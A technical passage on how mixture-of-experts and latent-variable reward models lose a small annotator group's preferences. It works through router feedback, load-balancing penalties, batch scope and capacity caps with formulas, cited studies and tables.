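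Collapse can also happen with discrete codes, because the encoder can still match the prior for every user. A prior that gives two codes equal probability also raises the KL penalty for marking a type that makes up 5% of users. The penalty is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for every user, compared with an average of 0.199 nats under a prior that learns the true shares.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* keeps a continuous user variable but combines the evidence differently. It turns each of a user's past comparisons into a normal distribution, then multiplies these to get the user's distribution. That distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate, so it describes a user with two comparisons less precisely than one with twenty.

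*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports that collapse also occurs outside language models, with VPL in simulated control tasks that have many possible states and long sequences of actions.

The best evidence from real people shows that a latent variable can carry a good deal of information about a person. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, adapted VPL to the World Values Survey, using 5,652 respondents from the United States and Britain. Their encoder reads about 130 of a person's answers, and the scorer predicts the rest. They compared three versions of z on people absent from training:

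| Latent variable given to the scorer | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| A neutral value for the whole population | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Another respondent's | 70.2% | 55.1% |

If the scorer had ignored z, the three rows would be the same. The setting was favourable, though, because survey questions ask about values directly and 130 answers are far more than the number of chatbot comparisons most annotators could supply. About eight answers were enough for 94% of the gain when z was used to steer a language model's responses and a program chose the questions.

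Even with the mirror loss and a further safeguard that exempts a minimum amount of information from the penalty, six of the 15 runs in Xu and colleagues' search for good settings collapsed. The median β was 0.078 in those six and 0.082 in the other nine, so penalty strength again does not explain the collapses. The size of z may matter. All three runs with 32 dimensions succeeded, compared with two of six with 16 dimensions and four of six with 64.

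The procedure also includes the kind of search that can recover an absorbed preference. After the encoder produces an initial value of z for a user, the program adjusts it for 100 steps to fit the user's known answers, while the scorer stays fixed.

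## How experts in a mixture stop serving a small group

A mixture of experts could serve a divided population if one expert learned to favour reassuring medical answers and another learned to favour blunt ones. But the experts have no roles at the start of training. They develop roles from the same comparisons that train them, and in the medical example 95% of those comparisons come from the majority.

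### The feedback loop

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues observed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that a router tends to settle on the same few experts. The experts it happens to favour early get more training and become more accurate, so it favours them even more.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) traced the loop to individual updates in sparse mixtures, where the router sends each token to only a few experts. When a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the expert and the part of the router that selects it, and both adjustments are along the direction of the token's internal representation. A token doesn't update the experts it isn't sent to, or the parts of the router that select them.

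He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, put a number on the disadvantage. For an expert that the router selects with probability p,

expected gradient = p × average gradient on the inputs the expert receives

expected number of updates in T steps = p × T

If the expert has a probability p of 0.05 of being selected at each step, it can expect 50 updates in 1,000 steps. Assuming the selections are independent, a standard bound puts the chance of 25 or fewer updates at no more than 0.2%, so the count will rarely fall far below 50. The two formulas describe the same loss of training, so multiplying them would count it twice. With one input per step, the expert gets few updates, each at full size. With large batches, it gets an update at nearly every step, but averaging over the batch makes each one smaller.

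In a mixture like MiCRo, where every expert contributes to every prediction, an expert's gradient is likewise proportional to its routing weight. Even an expert that served only the 50 blunt annotators, and served them perfectly, would have a p of 0.05, so it would learn more slowly than the majority's expert.

The feedback loop doesn't always make the imbalance grow. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced it to two experts with one score each. Selection raises an expert's score with strength a, all scores decay at rate γ, and a temperature T sets how sharply the router responds to the difference between scores. An even split is stable as long as a is below 2γT. Above that, any small initial asymmetry decides which expert gets most of the inputs. With γ and T both equal to 1, the threshold is 2, and at a strength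 of 3 the experts end up with 93% and 7% of the inputs. Undoing the imbalance then takes a push beyond a second threshold. Selection raises an expert's score in this model however well the expert predicts, so the result shows that feedback alone can cause collapse. It doesn't show how often real training crosses the threshold.

A neglected expert can recover, though often slowly. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) proved in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that when there are two experts and the neglected one has a steady advantage, its recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its routing probability. An expert whose probability has fallen to 0.5% therefore needs about ten times as long to recover as one at 5%. With more experts, recovery can be much faster under some conditions.

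The researchers also trained a small language model with eight experts per layer and no load balancing, and pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4%. The expert took 796 steps on average to return to 5%, counting runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 as 1,024. The suppressed experts had previously been in regular use, so they were still useful when the router selected them again, whereas an expert that never learned the blunt preference would not be.

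### Two experts and a 5% minority

Suppose two experts score the contested medical pair. One leans slightly towards the reassuring answer, with a margin of +0.2, and the other slightly towards the blunt answer, with a margin of −0.2. The router sees only the prompt and gives each a weight of 0.5. The mixture's probability for the reassuring answer is

P = 0.5 × σ(0.2) + 0.5 × σ(−0.2) = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.5

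Differentiating the loss gives the pull of one comparison on an expert with weight w and margin m:

reassuring choice: w × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / P, upwards

blunt choice: w × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / (1 − P), downwards

Since P is 0.5, each choice pulls with the same strength, about 0.25, whichever group makes it. The majority makes 19 times as many choices, so the total pull on the blunt-leaning expert is 19 times as strong towards the reassuring answer as towards the blunt one. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the expert's margin turns positive after ten updates.

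The way the mixture assigns credit does not protect this expert. The expert predicts the blunt choices better than the reassuring ones, so it gets slightly more credit for them, 55% against 45%. But each reassuring choice produces a larger correction because the expert predicts it less well, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Training ends when the mixture predicts the reassuring answer with probability 0.95, as a single reward model would. A mixture with one fully reassuring expert at weight 0.95 and one fully blunt expert at weight 0.05 makes the same prediction, so it has the same loss. With single anonymous comparisons, the loss therefore doesn't favour this split, even though it would be useful to the 50 who prefer blunt answers.

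### What would preserve the blunt lean

A router that takes the annotator's identity as input can send the two groups to different experts. Suppose it gives each annotator a weight of s on the expert closer to her preferences and 1 − s on the other. The majority's influence on the blunt-leaning expert is then 19(1 − s)/s times the minority's. This ratio is still 2.1 at s = 0.9, and the minority has more influence only when s exceeds 0.95.

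A router that starts from equal weights is far from that point, so the blunt lean disappears about as quickly as before. It can come back, however, because separating the groups now lowers the loss. In this example, the lean disappeared within ten updates, but once the two experts are nearly identical, a small difference between them takes roughly 300 updates to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

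The router also needs clear information about the annotator. For a simple router trained on squared error, Xu and colleagues showed that how quickly two groups' routing first separates depends on the difference between the groups' input features. If the features are identical, their routing doesn't separate at all.

Several comparisons per person help even if the router has no other information about her. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each user to a cluster by multiplying the probabilities that the cluster's reward model gives to all of her labels. In the medical pair, this method would accumulate evidence about a person across her comparisons. The table shows the ratio of the majority's pull on the blunt-leaning expert to the minority's, assuming that everyone chooses consistently and each expert is credited in proportion to how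 well it predicts the person's whole record.

| Comparisons per person on this issue | Initial margins ±0.2 | Initial margins ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.95 | nearly 0 |

The expert keeps its preference for bluntness where the figure is below 1. With n comparisons per person and initial margins of ±a, this requires a(n − 1) > ln 19. A larger initial margin can therefore make up for fewer comparisons, and vice versa, but only comparisons about directness count towards n.

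Grouping by person has worked in practice. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper on training for diverse preferences, alternated between assigning users to groups and refitting each group's reward model. After four rounds, every user was in the right group.

But small clusters can still overfit, as Kim and colleagues warn. They stabilise these clusters by also giving every user a small weight in the clusters she doesn't belong to. If that weight exceeds 50/950, or about 5%, the 950 other annotators have more total weight in the medical cluster than the 50 medical annotators do.

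Starting the experts with larger opposite margins can also preserve the lean when the router is blind and each person makes only one comparison. At initial margins of ±0.2, the expert's margin changes about 2.5 times as fast as the router's log-odds. At ±3, the log-odds change 20 times as fast as the margin, so the router shifts its weight to the reassuring expert before the blunt one has changed much. The blunt expert survives with hardly any weight, and the preference is absorbed in the sense defined earlier, because a few examples could train the router to use that expert when appropriate.

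Random initialisation rarely gives a small group such a start. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) studies data that fall into clusters, each with its own linear rule. Each expert starts at a randomly drawn data point, and the proof requires at least one expert to start in every cluster. The number of experts needed for this grows as 1 divided by the rarest cluster's share of the data.

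If a cluster holds 5% of the data, eight randomly placed experts will all miss it 66% of the time. For a 95% chance that at least one expert lands in it, you need 59 experts, and for a 1% cluster you need about 300. In the simulations, the experts' own starting values mattered little once their starting positions covered all the clusters. Coverage at the start was decisive when the clusters were far apart, because an expert could not cross the gap later.

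These clusters are visible in the input. More random experts would help the 50 only if the router's input also distinguished them from the majority. A developer who already knows some members of the group can avoid relying on chance by training one expert on their comparisons first, much as PAFO starts its final model from a minority specialist.

### Three different failures

**Some experts are never used.** *Robust Experts*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, describes how this can begin before the first update. Random starting weights give some experts higher scores than others, and an expert that the router never selects gets no gradient. In the medical case, the model might have four experts but use only one, and so behave like an ordinary reward model. This failure is easy to detect by counting how often the router picks each expert, and load-balancing losses target it directly.

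**Experts can be used equally and still compute the same function.** *Expert Race* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, illustrates this with a toy example in which four experts share four tokens and each token goes to two experts. Experts 1 and 2 both take the first two tokens, and experts 3 and 4 both take the other two. Every expert processes two tokens, so the load is perfectly balanced. But each pair always works together and amounts to one wider expert, so choosing two of the four experts for a token is in effect choosing one of two.

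Yuan and colleagues respond with an extra loss that discourages the router from repeatedly selecting the same pairs. *Function Over Form* (2026) argues that redundancy is common because experts trained with standard gradient descent often don't differ unless something explicitly encourages them to.

Both medical experts end up favouring the reassuring answer, and the router still gives both substantial weight, so their usage counts would look normal. A developer would have to compare the experts' margins on contested pairs to notice that no expert prefers the blunt answer.

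**One expert can serve two groups with opposed preferences.** Suppose the 50 share an expert with 100 other annotators because all 150 like short answers, but the 100 want reassurance. On the medical pair, the expert's comparisons split two to one, so it learns a margin of ln 2, about 0.7, in favour of the reassuring answer. That prediction is wrong for the 50. More balanced use would not help, because the expert is already in regular use. A penalty on similarity between experts would not help either, because this expert already differs from the others. The 50 need either another expert or a router that can distinguish them from the 100.

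Kiselev produced a simple version of this failure. He trained two experts, each able to fit one straight line, on data that followed a different line on each side of zero. When he biased the router strongly enough towards one expert, that expert had to fit both lines and the error rose.

An expert can also receive conflicting updates when routing works as intended. *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model* (2024) found tokens in the same expert that had very similar representations but pushed its parameters in conflicting directions. A router that groups inputs by similarity will put such tokens together. Two annotators who disagree about the same medical pair are an extreme case, because the text they judge is identical.

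### Are rarely used experts expendable?

An expert that specialised in a small group's preference would be among the least used, so a developer who wanted a smaller model might remove it first. In two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, He and colleagues tested what the least used experts contribute. They ranked the experts by how often the router selected them, removed the least used and measured average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems. The number of experts active per token stayed at four in the first model and six in the second.

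| Share of experts kept | GPT-OSS-20B (32 experts) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (64 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| 75% | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| 50% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| 37.5% | 16.5% | 34.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Keeping only the most-used 75% of experts lowered the score by 13.4 points in one model and 10.3 in the other. Activating all the remaining experts for every token made the results worse, at 56.8% and 68.4%. He and colleagues conclude that indispensable knowledge is scattered among the rarely used experts.

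That conclusion is less certain for DeepSeek. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the researchers removed no experts but activated five per token instead of six, so some of the damage from pruning may come from disturbing a model that depends on a particular combination of experts. The conclusion is better supported for GPT-OSS, where activating three experts instead of four lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

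Their remedy is to keep a few experts, usually two per layer, permanently active during further training. The router still sets the weight of each of these "condenser" experts for a given token, but it can't switch them off, so the factor p doesn't apply to them. Other experts that are less useful for the task gradually become less active. Adding condensers raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 71.2% to 73.1% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 59.4% to 63.4% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Accuracy fell when the router was allowed to switch the condensers off after training, which suggests that these experts had acquired knowledge the model needed.

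He et al. measured mathematical and commonsense reasoning rather than preferences, so the remedy may not carry over to preference data. An always-active expert receives gradients from every group in proportion to that group's share of the data. On the medical pair, this means the larger group again outweighs the smaller one 19 to 1, unless the router's input shows who is judging.

*One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a study of planning across several tasks, found that conflicting gradients were concentrated in the expert shared by all inputs and almost absent from the eight experts that received routed inputs. One expert can hold knowledge of both arithmetic and algebra without contradiction, but it can't hold preferences for both blunt and reassuring answers unless something in the input indicates which preference applies.

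## What load balancing asks of a small group

Developers use load balancing to counter the feedback loop between router and experts. It can keep an expert in use when the router would otherwise stop sending it comparisons, including an expert that has begun to score blunt medical answers higher. But the 50 annotators who want such answers supply only 5% of the comparisons, far less than an equal share, which is 50% with two experts and 25% with four. Under strict balancing, the rest of their expert's load has to come from the majority.

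### Why engineers balance the load

Engineers balance the load to keep every expert learning and to stop overloaded chips from delaying the rest. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoE Routing Testbed* that engineers have often confused these two goals. Maximum speed requires nearly equal loads at every step, which is much stricter than what is needed to prevent useless experts, namely that each expert gets a meaningful amount of training over the whole run.

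Speed is usually a weak reason to balance loads in a reward model. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, build MiCRo-style mixtures in which each expert is a single linear layer on a shared network, and every expert scores every answer. An unpopular expert in such a model wastes almost no computing time, so the developer can tolerate uneven loads as long as every expert keeps learning. Language-model engineers can also even out the work without changing which expert handles which input. According to Li's survey, DeepSeek-V3 does this by copying its busiest experts onto several chips when the model is in use.

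### Three penalties and a bias rule

The most common method is an extra loss. For a batch of inputs and K experts, let f_i be the share of inputs that the router sends to expert i, and P_i the average probability that the router gives to that expert. The loss is

L = K × Σ f_i × P_i

Training adds L, multiplied by a weight λ, to the main loss. Since f_i is a count, it has no gradient, and training can reduce L only by changing the probabilities. It lowers an expert's probability most when f_i is large, so the busiest experts lose inputs to the others.

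Reward models in which every expert contributes to every input have no counts, only weights. *PrefMoE* therefore penalises the squared deviation of each expert's average weight from an equal share:

L = Σ (P_i − 1/K)²

Wang and Mu's group instead maximises the entropy of the average weights, H(P) = −Σ P_i ln P_i, which is largest when all the averages are equal. Their loss is −H(P)/ln K.

This table gives the three measures for four experts, assuming that f and P are equal:

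| Average use of the four experts | f times P | Squared deviation | Entropy, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.08 | 0.27 | 68% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 | 0.75 | 0% |

When f equals P, the first loss is exactly 1 plus K times the second. Candocia and colleagues interpret the first loss in this case as K divided by the effective number of experts in use. In the middle row, the model has four experts but effectively uses 1.92. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the squared and entropy penalties in one family of penalties, all of which are lowest when average use is equal across experts.

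All these penalties work against unused experts, but not against experts that have all learned the same preference.

The remaining method changes the router's choices directly and adds no loss. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the version that DeepSeek used to train its V3 and V4 models:

1. Give every expert a bias of zero.
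2. Send each input to the experts with the highest sum of router score and bias.
3. Update the network on the main loss, treating the biases as constants.
4. After each batch, lower the bias of every expert above the target load by a small constant, such as 0.001, and raise the bias of every expert below it by the same amount.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the change is proportional to how far the load is from its target.

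Biases are attractive because they leave the main loss unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a stronger balancing loss can harm the main task when its gradient conflicts with specialisation. In Han and Zhong's tests on language models with a billion parameters, the bias rule gave a lower validation loss than the balancing loss (3.654 against 3.690), but somewhat less even loads. In the *Slicing and Dicing* experiments, Li and colleagues found that imbalance rose drastically with the number of experts when they used biases.

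With a balancing penalty, training can still give the 50 a separate expert if the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. The bias rule allows no such tradeoff, because it keeps raising the blunt expert's bias as long as that expert is below its target load. Router scores in Han and Zhong's model lie between 0 and 1, and the rule narrows the gap between an overfull and an underfull expert by 0.002 per batch, so 500 batches are enough to override the strongest possible preference for the fuller expert.

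Han and Zhong also prove that, when scores are fixed, inputs move only from fuller to emptier experts, and only if their two adjusted scores are already within 0.002 of each other. The rule therefore never moves the 50 minority comparisons out of an underfull expert. It adds majority comparisons to that expert, starting with those whose two scores are closest.

### The ceiling that exact balance sets

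Suppose the router sends each of T inputs to one of K experts, and every expert receives exactly T/K of them. A minority with a share e of the inputs supplies eT. Even if all of these go to the same expert, the minority's share of that expert's load is at most

eT / (T/K) = K × e

or 100%, if K × e is larger than 1.

| Number of experts | Minority of 1% | Minority of 5% | Minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
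| 2 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 medical comparisons and four experts, load balancing gives each expert 250. At best, the router sends all 50 minority comparisons to the same expert, along with 200 majority comparisons. If everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time, that expert learns to predict the reassuring answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Minority comparisons outnumber majority ones in that expert only if K × e, the number of experts times the minority's share of the data, exceeds one half. A 5% group therefore needs at least 11 experts.

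The figures are upper limits. With 20 experts, the router can send the 50 minority comparisons to their own expert and still balance the load perfectly. The load is also perfectly balanced if every expert receives the same mixture of 95% majority and 5% minority comparisons.

Language models usually send each token to several experts. If each of T tokens goes to k of K experts and the load is balanced, every expert receives kT/K tokens. A group that supplies a fraction e of the tokens can then make up at most K × e / k of any expert's tokens. According to the expert counts in Li's survey, Mixtral 8×7B has 8 experts and uses 2 per token, so the ceiling for a 5% group is 20%. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 and uses 8, so the ceiling doesn't affect any group above about 3%.

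The ceiling does less harm if the majority's comparisons in the shared expert are about questions on which both groups agree, such as which of two recipes is clearer. Real datasets contain many such questions. The router could fill the blunt expert's quota with recipe comparisons and send the majority's medical comparisons elsewhere. All experts would then have equal loads, and nothing in the blunt expert's training would contradict the minority's 50 comparisons. But the router would need both the annotator's identity and the topic of the question as inputs. With only the annotator's identity, it has to route all of a person's comparisons together, so the 200 majority comparisons would include ones that favor reassurance.

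A penalty, unlike exact balance, lets the router exceed the ceiling but raises the loss when it does. With two experts, giving the 50 their own expert produces average use of 95% and 5%. The f times P loss is then 2 × (0.95² + 0.05²) = 1.81, which is 0.81 above its balanced value. Knowing each person's type lowers the main loss by 0.080 per medical comparison, as calculated for the latent-variable models. The separation therefore reduces the total loss if λ is below about 0.1. If only one comparison in ten concerns directness and the router's only input is the annotator's identity, the limit falls to about 0.01. Published values of λ for language models are close to that. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.008 in its main comparison, and Falke and colleagues used 0.002 for their largest models.

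### A router that treats every input alike

The easiest way to satisfy a balance penalty is to ignore the input. If a router gives each of four experts a weight of 25% for every comparison, their average weights are equal, the squared deviation is zero and the entropy is at its maximum. The f times P loss is also 1, because every P_i is 1/K and the f_i add to 1. All four experts then receive the same training signal, apart from differences in their starting values.

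Some reward models come very close to this state. Wang and Mu's group measured the entropy of routing for individual inputs in two conventional mixtures and found it was 99.6% and 100.0% of the maximum possible. In *LoRA-Mixer*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) also blame the f times P loss for making routers use all experts equally regardless of the input.

The usual remedy is to reward decisive routing as well. In *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), a paper on language-model architecture, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues state the combined goal compactly:

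I = H(average weights) − average of H(weights for one input)

The first term is large when the experts share the work equally, and the second is small when each input goes mainly to one expert. The difference is the mutual information between inputs and experts, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about which expert will process it. It is zero when the routing doesn't depend on the input.

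A decisive router can still make the wrong distinction. The table compares three ways of using two experts in the medical case, in nats:

| Routing | Entropy of average weights | Average entropy per input | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison 50–50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The 50 to one expert, the 950 to the other | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Short prompts to one expert, long prompts to the other, in equal numbers | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

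The combined objective favours the second row over indifference, but it favours the split by prompt length much more. Only the main loss rewards the router for separating people by taste. The conflict shrinks as the number of experts grows. In a four-expert model, the 50 can have one expert while the majority divides equally among the other three, which puts the entropy of the average weights at 90% of its maximum. With 20 experts, the entropy can reach its maximum, so the conflict disappears.

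Wang and Mu's group gives both terms a weight of 0.5 in a reward model. At that weight, giving the 50 a separate expert in a four-expert model would raise the penalty by 0.052 compared with an equal split. This increase is smaller than the gain of 0.080 if every comparison concerns directness, but much larger than the gain of 0.008 if one in ten does.

### Balancing within a small batch

Developers calculate the penalty on one batch at a time, and a small batch may contain no comparisons from the minority. If each comparison has a 5% chance of coming from one of the 50, a random batch of 32 has a 19% chance (0.95³²) of containing none. The penalty still pushes the router to use every expert equally in such a batch. With four experts, it favours sending eight majority comparisons to the expert that the 50 use.

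| Comparisons in the batch | Expected number from the 5% group | Chance that the group is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 32 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 128 | 6.4 | 0.14% |
| 512 | 25.6 | practically zero |

Small batches also penalise decisive routing when the loads are equal over the whole dataset. Suppose 20 groups of equal size each have their own expert. Random variation makes the groups' numbers unequal in any one batch, and for a batch of B comparisons the expected f times P loss works out as

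1 + (K − 1)/B

With 20 experts, the loss is 1.59 for a batch of 32 and 1.04 for a batch of 512. A router that gives every expert equal probability always has a loss of 1. Chen and colleagues describe the general cause, which is that the penalty is convex, so its average over many batches is higher than its value for the average batch. They propose basing the penalty on a running average of the router's probabilities over recent batches. A 5% group then contributes to that average even when the current batch contains none of its members.

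Qiu and colleagues showed how much the scope of balancing matters in large language models. Many training programs split each batch across chips and calculate f separately for each chip's portion, called a micro-batch. A micro-batch often contains only a few passages, sometimes all from the same field. If they are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over every expert, so no expert can specialise in it.

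The researchers instead summed the counts across chips and calculated the penalty from the totals. This requires the chips to exchange only one number per expert. When there were too few chips to cover the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulated the counts over several steps.

| Model and training data | Passages balanced together | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
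|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6% |
| same | 32 | 8.062 | 42.1% |
| same | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5% |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0% |
| same | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8% |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0% |
| same | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3% |

Wider balancing also produced experts that concentrated on particular fields. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection rates differed little between code, mathematics and literature, and none exceeded 15%. When balancing covered the whole batch, many experts' rates exceeded 20% on mathematics. Wider balancing also improved the bias rule, lowering perplexity on the smallest model from 8.521 to 8.080. According to the published version of the paper, the Qwen3 mixture models use Qiu and colleagues' method.

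A weaker penalty did not have the same effect. Cutting its weight to a half or an eighth lowered the smallest model's perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154 and 8.159 respectively. Switching from narrow to wide balancing during training helped less than using wide balancing from the start. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.199 with wide balancing throughout, 7.283 with a switch at step 10,000, and 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout. Routing choices apparently settle early, so relaxing the balancing late in training may not produce a specialisation that failed to form earlier.

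The gain could have come from the larger number of tokens or from their greater variety. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues calculated the counts from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so the gain came from the greater variety.

That conclusion doesn't extend to small batches of human comparisons. A micro-batch in this test had four passages of 4,096 tokens, so a random sample of that size would include about 800 tokens from a field that makes up 5% of the data. A random batch of 32 comparisons would include only one or two from a group that makes up 5% of the data. For reward models, the number of comparisons matters as well as their variety.

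### Measuring specialisation and balance together

Falke and colleagues built their testbed to measure how much specialisation a balancing method allows. They trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that the language could usually be identified from a single token. Each model had 32 experts and sent every token to four of them, so each of the eight languages could have exactly four experts to itself.

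For comparison, they built a reference router that sends each token to experts reserved for the token's language. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the tokens that clearly belong to one language. The reference router worked best when it controlled about half of the tokens and let the model route the rest freely, and it then beat every learned router they tested.

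They used two measures:

purity = average over experts of the largest share that any one language has in the expert's tokens

utilisation = Σ min(f_i, 1/K)

Purity is 100% if each expert receives tokens from only one language, counting only tokens that clearly belong to a language. Utilisation is 100% if all experts have equal loads and falls when some are underused.

The researchers trained 98 versions to compare the f times P loss and the bias rule with two assignment methods. One uses an auction algorithm to give every expert exactly the same number of tokens. The other, Sinkhorn routing, repeatedly rescales the router's scores until the loads are nearly equal. They balanced loads over 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 passages and varied the balancing strength where the method allowed it.

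With balancing over single passages, a weaker penalty raised purity but lowered utilisation almost linearly. Balancing over more passages allowed both to be high at once. All four methods worked well at a wide scope, and the choice of method mattered much less than the scope. Models that scored higher on a combined measure of purity and utilisation also tended to have lower validation loss (rank correlation −0.80).

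To check the result at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data, balancing the load over 4, 16 or 64 passages. All the models reached about 96% utilisation, but those balanced over more passages had clearly lower validation loss. The largest improvements were on specialised texts, such as scientific papers and mathematics, rather than general web pages.

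The testbed does not show what happens to a small group, because Falke and colleagues deliberately made all eight languages the same size so that balance and specialisation would not conflict. With 32 experts, four per token and a share of one eighth for each language, the ceiling formula K × e / k gives 32 × 0.125 / 4, or 1, so every language can fill its own experts completely under perfect balance. They also tried 32 experts with seven languages and 40 experts with eight. If the languages were still of equal size, the ceilings are 1.14 and 1.25, so balance would not have forced any language to share an expert in those tests either.

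The large models are closer to the small-group case because their training data contained fields of naturally different sizes. Their gains on scientific and mathematical text suggest that wide balancing can help less common material. But with 128 experts and four per token, the ceiling affects only groups below about 3%, and the results don't show how performance depended on a field's share of the data.

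Purity would also be a poor measure for the medical annotators. The table applies both measures to four experts, with the majority and the minority in place of the languages:

| Routing of the 1,000 comparisons | Purity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert receives 95% majority and 5% minority comparisons | 95% | 100% |
| The 50 share one expert with 200 others, and the remaining 750 divide among three | 95% | 100% |
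| The 50 have their own expert, and the 950 divide among three | 100% | 80% |

The first two rows have identical scores, although the minority makes up 5% of its experts' load in one and 20% in the other. A router that mixed everything equally would have a purity of 12.5% in the testbed, but with one dominant group, the same router scores 95% without separating anyone. A developer who wants high scores on both measures would also have little reason to prefer the third row, the only one in which the 50 are not outnumbered in their own expert.

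Candocia and colleagues studied a simpler model whose theory allows groups of unequal size. They ran simulations with more experts than groups. When they did not constrain the average use of each expert, the model concentrated its routing on about as many experts as there were groups. Balancing penalties spread the routing over more experts, and the researchers could no longer remove the surplus ones without losing accuracy. This supports letting average use follow the data once every group has an expert, but the simulated groups differed in their inputs, and the medical annotators do not.

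### Caps and dropped tokens

Some training programs also enforce balance with the per-expert load cap introduced earlier. Engineers call it token dropping when tokens above the cap skip the experts altogether.

Falke and colleagues found that strict caps prevented specialisation, with the highest purity falling as they tightened the limits. The best models became those with strong balancing over single passages, replacing those that combined high purity with high utilisation. This happened because only strong local balancing kept the loads under the local cap, and the damage from dropping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialised experts. Wide balancing therefore helps only if the cap is loose enough or there is no cap. Qiu and colleagues used no cap, and wide balancing made each training step take 5.8% longer in their largest model. Adding a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the main penalty's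 weight cut the slowdown to 2.6%.

For a small group, much depends on whether the program drops excess inputs or sends them to another expert. In an example with four experts, one handles the minority's 50 comparisons, three handle the majority's 950, and each expert's cap is c times an equal share of 250. With c = 1, the three majority experts can process 750 comparisons, which leaves 200 over. If the program drops those 200, the majority loses training data and the minority's expert is unaffected. If it sends them to the next available expert, they all go to the minority's expert, and the minority's share of that expert's inputs falls to 20%, the highest share possible when all four experts have equal loads.

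Raising the cap slightly above an equal share changes the result considerably. At c = 1.1, the 50 make up 29% of their expert's load after rerouting. At c = 1.25 they make up 80%, and above 1.27 the majority fits into its own three experts. With two experts instead of four, the cap would have to be 1.9 times an equal share for the majority to fit into one.

### From tokens to annotators

Qiu, Falke and their colleagues studied token routing in language models. The effect of batch size should carry over to reward models, because it follows from the formula for the penalty and from random variation in who is in a batch. The measured gains in perplexity and accuracy do not carry over. Neither does the finding that routers specialise when balancing is wide enough, because the text of a comparison doesn't show who is judging it in the way that a Korean token shows its language.

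When every expert scores every answer, there are no capacity limits or dropped tokens. The standard bias rule has no direct equivalent either, because it changes which experts the router selects, and here all of them are used. The penalties on average weights apply unchanged.

The K × e ceiling also holds for weights, but it causes less error in a model that combines its experts' predictions. The table gives the probability that a fully trained model would assign to a member of the 5% group choosing the blunt answer. The correct value is 90%. The calculation assumes that all comparisons concern directness, that the router has access to the annotator's identity and that the experts' average use is exactly equal.

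| Number of experts | Ceiling | Each comparison goes to one expert | Model mixes probabilities, as in MiCRo | Model mixes scores, as in PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 29% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 26% | 63% | 90% |
| 8 | 40% | 42% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

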